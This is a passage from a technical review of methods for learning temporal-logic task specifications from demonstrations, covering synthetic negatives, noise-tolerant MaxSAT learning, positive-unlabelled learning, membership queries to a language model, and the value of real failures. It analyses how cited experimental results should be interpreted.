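A learner with only successful demonstrations has no failures to test its formula on. Counting how many held-out manufactured negatives the formula rejects is easy but circular, because the same generator also made the training negatives. A high score shows that the learner has picked up the assumption about failure built into the generator, which may differ from what the demonstrator would count as failure.

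Suppose the demonstrator intends GOAL and always follows one of her four routes. In the first three rows of the table, half of the test data are her demonstrations and half are synthetic negatives. In the last row, she labels every possible four-step trace herself.

| Test data | Accuracy of GOAL, the correct formula | Accuracy of ORDER |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and uniform random strings | 66% | 97% |
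| Demonstrations and the 15 traces made by deletions and swaps | 60% | 100% |
| Demonstrations and random runs in the locked building | 94% | 94% |
| All 256 four-step traces, labelled by the demonstrator | 100% | 37% |

ORDER wrongly rejects successes such as gnnn, so only a test that includes successes outside the demonstrator's routine can reveal this error. Adding real failures to the first three tests would not reveal it, because ORDER already rejects every trace without a goal.

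Held-out synthetic negatives can still show that a learner has memorised its training data, since a formula that merely lists the training negatives will accept many new ones. They are more useful if somebody judges a sample of them to check that they really are failures, which takes a few minutes for 20 traces. If 14 of 20 uniform strings are successes, the correct formula can score only about 65% on a balanced test, and a formula that scores 97% must be wrong. If none of the 20 is a success, the false-failure rate is probably below 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

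### What the LATMOS scores measure

Zhan and colleagues tested LATMOS, the network that learns from demonstrations with random endings, in three settings. Their main measure, acceptance accuracy, is the share of sequences the model correctly accepts or rejects.

The first setting, without synthetic negatives, used 1,000 sequences from each of three known automata. The best version of LATMOS scored 100%, and so did ALERGIA, an older program that builds an automaton from the frequencies in successful sequences. When the training signals contained noise, that version of LATMOS scored 79% or 68%, depending on the amount of noise. When the test sequences contained transitions missing from the training data, it scored 86%. ALERGIA scored 0 in all three of these tests.

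ALERGIA's score of zero is odd. Zhan and colleagues explain that ALERGIA needs exact matches between symbols, so it presumably rejected every sequence. But a model that rejects every sequence classifies every failure correctly. Unless they computed the score differently from their definition, the harder test sets therefore contained no failures, and a model that accepted every sequence would have scored 100%.

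In the second setting, the cooking and repair videos, acceptance accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 90.7%, depending on the pretrained network. Zhan and colleagues don't state where the negative test sequences came from. The dataset supplies successful performances, and the paper describes no negatives except the random feature points used in training. If the test negatives were made the same way, the 90.7% measures how well the model detects random points that follow the real opening of a performance. If there were no test negatives, it measures how often the model accepts a successful performance.

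Neither reading shows how the model would judge a realistic mistake. For example, the paper shows two almost identical video frames, one captioned "add salt" and the other "add sugar", and a cook who confused the two would still produce natural footage.

Zhan and colleagues also trained a second output on top of the finished model to name the current step from 629 possible steps. This check is not circular, because annotators had labelled the steps. Compared with recognising each segment on its own, accuracy rose from 35.2% to 46.4% and from 36.8% to 44.8% for the two best video-only feature extractors, but fell from 80.6% to 62.6% with features from both captions and video. Some of the gains may come from the model's access to earlier segments, and the experiment does not test the failure labels.

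In the third setting, a robot in a small grid world had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. LATMOS guided the search for a plan, and its image-based version often explored hardly more states than the plan contained. The simulated world determines whether a plan works, so this evidence doesn't depend on the synthetic negatives. But the goal lies behind the door, as in the locked building, so GOAL and ORDER would lead to the same plans.

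### Test negatives from a known specification

A tester who writes the specification first can use it to label traces soundly. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* for GR(1), a class of LTL formulas that engineers use for hardware and robot controllers. A GR(1) formula requires the system to keep certain guarantees if the environment keeps certain assumptions. For each known specification, they generated 20 positive and 20 negative traces. A constraint solver built half of each class, and the other half came from random sampling. The solver's positive traces satisfy both the assumptions and the guarantees, and its negative traces satisfy the assumptions but break at least one guarantee.

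The solver matters because a formula of this kind is true whenever an assumption fails. Take the specification "if the window stays shut, the agent reaches the goal". Any trace in which the window opens satisfies it, even if the agent does nothing, so that trace can't test the guarantee. Random traces often break the assumptions, but the ten negatives from the solver are certain to test a guarantee.

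Kouteili and colleagues' learner found a formula for all 60 GR(1) specifications within three minutes each, while an existing learner for general LTL found one for 33. On 60 specifications outside the GR(1) class, their learner found 38 formulas and the general learner found 18. Each formula had to separate only 40 traces of six steps each, which many formulas can do, so success doesn't show that the learner recovered the original specification. Kouteili and colleagues also checked whether a controller could satisfy each formula whatever the environment did, and found that none could for 12 of the general learner's 51 formulas.

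Researchers can also use known specifications to test a method that manufactures its own negatives. They give the method only successful traces and compare the learned formula with the original. The result depends on which specifications they choose. Deletions and swaps would score well on a benchmark of ordered sequences like ORDER, but poorly on a benchmark of tasks like GOAL. A fairer benchmark would include pairs of tasks with the same demonstrations. No method can get both tasks in a pair right, so the results would show which assumption the method makes.

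### Relearning with different generators

An engineer can learn several formulas from the same demonstrations, each with negatives from a different generator, and keep only the conditions that all the formulas imply. This should remove conditions that depend on the peculiarities of one generator.

Suppose a learner has to choose between GOAL and ORDER. Both formulas require the agent to reach the goal, but ORDER also requires the key and the door. With uniform strings as negatives, the learner picks ORDER. With random runs in the locked building as negatives, the two formulas reject the same runs, so it picks GOAL because GOAL is smaller. Leaving out the key and the door does no harm in the locked building, because the agent needs them to reach the goal. If the task is ORDER and somebody later opens the window, GOAL is too loose, because it accepts runs that reach the goal without the key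 and the door.

The check is weaker than it looks because generators that label every trace a failure can't contradict one another. The check removes a condition only if some generator produces no negatives that the condition is needed to reject. With deletions alone, for example, F k ∧ F d ∧ F g rejects all the negatives, so the check drops the order of the events even if the task is ORDER. Uniform strings and deletions both favour requiring the key, even if the task is GOAL. All the formulas also come from the same demonstrations, so a demonstrator's habit can remain in them however many generators are used.

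### Letting the learner overrule some labels

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) makes Neider and Gavran's exact method tolerate noise by replacing its SAT solver with a MaxSAT solver. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy every hard constraint, and it maximizes the total weight of the soft constraints it satisfies. Here the hard constraints ensure that the solution encodes a well-formed formula and evaluates it correctly on each trace, while the soft constraints require the formula to agree with the labels. Like the exact method, this one tries increasing formula sizes, but it stops at the first size where the best formula misclassifies at most a fraction κ of the traces.

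The experiment with 148 samples and 5% of labels changed at random comes from this work. The full results show how much the choice of κ matters.

| Learner | Timeouts, correct labels | Timeouts, 5% wrong labels | Average size, correct labels | Average size, 5% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 36 | 124 | 3.76 | 5.96 |
| κ = 0.1% | 47 | 130 | 3.47 | 4.89 |
| κ = 5% | 27 | 87 | 2.86 | 2.95 |
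| κ = 10% | 26 | 40 | 2.59 | 2.54 |

Even with correct labels, a tolerance of 10% produced shorter formulas than the exact method. The exact method finds the smallest formula that fits every label, so any shorter formula must misclassify at least one correctly labelled trace. A tolerant learner can therefore miss a real rule if few traces break it. A variant that arranges small formulas in a decision tree timed out less often. On the samples with wrong labels, its fastest setting timed out 38 times, but its formulas had an average size of 57, too large for most people to read.

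Tolerance works well for rare, scattered errors. Suppose the task is GOAL and the data contain 50 demonstrations and 50 synthetic negatives, of which three are false failures. GOAL then misclassifies 3% of the traces, so an exact learner discards it, but a learner with κ = 5% can still return it.

A rule such as "every swap fails" causes much more trouble. Swapping neighbouring events in the four demonstrations gives six distinct traces that are not copies of a demonstration. ORDER classifies all ten traces correctly, but GOAL accepts the six swaps and so misclassifies 60% of the traces. The engineer could raise κ to 60% to let GOAL pass, but the formula "true" accepts the same ten traces and would pass too. More data doesn't help, because the rule gives the same wrong label to every new swap, so the share of errors stays the same.

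Gaglione and colleagues' method also allows a different weight for each trace. Someone who trusts the demonstrations more than the synthetic negatives could make agreement with the demonstrations a hard constraint and give the negatives low weights. In the example with the swaps, GOAL would still tie with "true" because the two formulas agree on all the data. Reweighting helps only if some of the negatives are sound and separate the correct formula from looser ones.

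### Treating synthetic traces as unlabelled

A generator doesn't know whether its traces succeed, so a learner could simply treat them as unlabelled. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 how to learn a classifier from labelled positive examples and unlabelled examples of both kinds. They assume that the labelled examples are a random sample of all the positive ones. In other words, every success in the data has the same probability c of carrying a label. Then, for any trace w,

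Pr(w has a label) = c · Pr(w is a success).

The learner trains an ordinary classifier to tell labelled from unlabelled examples, which estimates the probability that an example is labelled. It then estimates c, the probability that a successful example is labelled, by averaging the classifier's output over labelled examples held back from training. Dividing the classifier's output by c estimates the probability that an example is successful.

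Suppose the demonstrator intends GOAL and picks evenly among its 175 four-step successes, and the generator draws ten uniform synthetic traces for each demonstration. The ideal classifier gives every success a 13% chance of being a demonstration and every failure a 0% chance, so the usual 50% cut-off would reject everything. The average output on held-back demonstrations is also 13%, and dividing the classifier's outputs by that average gives 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The learner recovers GOAL even though 68% of the synthetic traces are successes, and the result doesn't depend on how many synthetic traces the generator draws.

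Elkan and Noto also describe a version in which each unlabelled example counts partly as a success and partly as a failure, with weights that add up to 1. A learner that accepts a weight for each trace, such as the MaxSAT method, could in principle use these weights to find a formula.

The selection assumption is demanding for traces because it requires the demonstrator to produce successes in the same proportions as the generator. The best ordinary classifier recovers the task from balanced data under the same condition. If the demonstrator follows only her four routes, the classifier gives each of them an 86% chance of being a demonstration and every other trace a chance of 0. This makes the estimate of c 86%, and the method then puts the share of uniform strings that succeed at 1.6%, when the true share is 68%. Treating the synthetic traces as unlabelled corrects for false failures among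 them, but not for a demonstrator's habits.

### Asking about the most informative trace

A learner can also ask for the labels it lacks, as Roy and Huang's does, through membership queries. The best trace to ask about divides the remaining formulas as evenly as possible. Of the candidates F n, GOAL, F(k ∧ F g) and ORDER, the first two accept ndgn and the other two reject it, so one answer removes half of them. The learner can then separate the remaining two by asking about kngn if ndgn is a failure, or nnnn if it is a success. Two answers are therefore enough to identify the right formula, as long as it is one of the four candidates.

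Asking a person who knows the task removes the conflict between soundness and informativeness, because they can say that ndgn is a success. They have to be careful, since an exact learner can't undo a wrong answer.

A simulator can answer only questions that its checker covers, such as whether the agent reached the goal. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L*LM*, put the questions to a language model that has a written description of the task. Their program works as follows:

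1. A solver finds two different automata, as small as possible, that fit the labels so far.
2. The program picks a trace on which they disagree.
3. The language model writes out its reasoning and answers "yes", "no" or "unsure". The program restricts the final answer to these three words.
4. If the answer is "yes" or "no", the program adds the label to the data. If it is "unsure", the program asks about another trace.
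5. After a fixed number of questions, the program returns the smallest automaton that fits.

They combined this with DISS, the search that relabels surprising alternatives to a demonstration, and ran it on the grid with lava, water, drying and recharging tiles. The demonstrations suggest some labels and the language model supplies others. Without any questions, DISS found no automaton that scored as well as the correct one within the allowed number of rounds. Results tended to improve with more questions per round, up to 32.

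Neither the description nor the demonstrations were enough alone. Even when the description contained all three rules, the program needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations to find a good automaton. When Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues left out the rule about drying off before recharging, the program did almost as well, because the demonstrations made up for the missing rule. These results come from a single task, and some of the learned automata were only nearly equivalent to the correct one.

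When the language model had no option to say "unsure", it often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then answered "yes" or "no" anyway. As a result, the automaton acquired features that neither the description nor the examples justified. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also tried Dana Angluin's 1987 query algorithm, which asks about individual transitions of the automaton. It did no better at any setting and often did worse. Many of its questions hardly mattered, but each one gave the model another chance to invent an answer.

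The model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, dates from 2023. In a conversation reproduced in the paper, it approves a sequence after checking only one of the three rules. Newer models probably apply written rules more reliably, but even a better model has no access to an intention that nobody wrote down. It may answer that climbing through the window doesn't count as a success because people normally use doors. Like "every edit fails", that label is an assumption, though a better informed one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues expect such common sense to help in some ways and hurt in others when a task has unusual rules, and they warn that biases in the model could end up in the specification.

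### What real failures add

Some learners have access to observed failures. In *Ergodic imitation*, Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues (2021) measured what such failures contribute when the demonstrators are beginners. They used recordings from an earlier study in which 24 people each made 90 attempts of 30 seconds to swing up a pole on a simulated cart and balance it. For each person, they took three successful attempts from the last 30 and three failures from the first 30. The failures took no extra effort to collect, because the participants had produced them while practising.

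Kalinowska and colleagues' method learns how much time the system should spend in each state by adding the time that successful attempts spent there and subtracting the time that failed attempts spent there. A controller then tries to reproduce this pattern. With only successful attempts, the controller did about as well as the participants' best attempts or better. With failures included, it kept the pole upright for significantly longer. They describe this as a comparison between equal amounts of data, but their example for one participant compares three successes with a set of three successes and three failures, so some of the benefit may come from the additional recordings.

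A second test avoids this problem. A simulated robot arm had to wipe a table without touching an object on it. Kalinowska and colleagues compared five successful demonstrations with a mixture of three successes and two failures. With the five successes, the arm sometimes hit the object. With the mixture, it never hit the object in ten runs, and its median success rate was 100%. With the two failures alone, the arm rarely hit the object but left much of the table unwiped.

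The experiments don't involve temporal formulas, and a method that records only the time spent in each state can't learn an order. In the running example, kdgn and gkdn contain the same events for the same number of steps, so such a method would treat them alike. The study is still relevant to collecting failures because its negative demonstrations include both honest attempts that went wrong and deliberate examples of what to avoid. An honest failure such as kdnn can't distinguish GOAL from ORDER, but a demonstrator can do so by deliberately climbing in through the window and labeling that as wrong.
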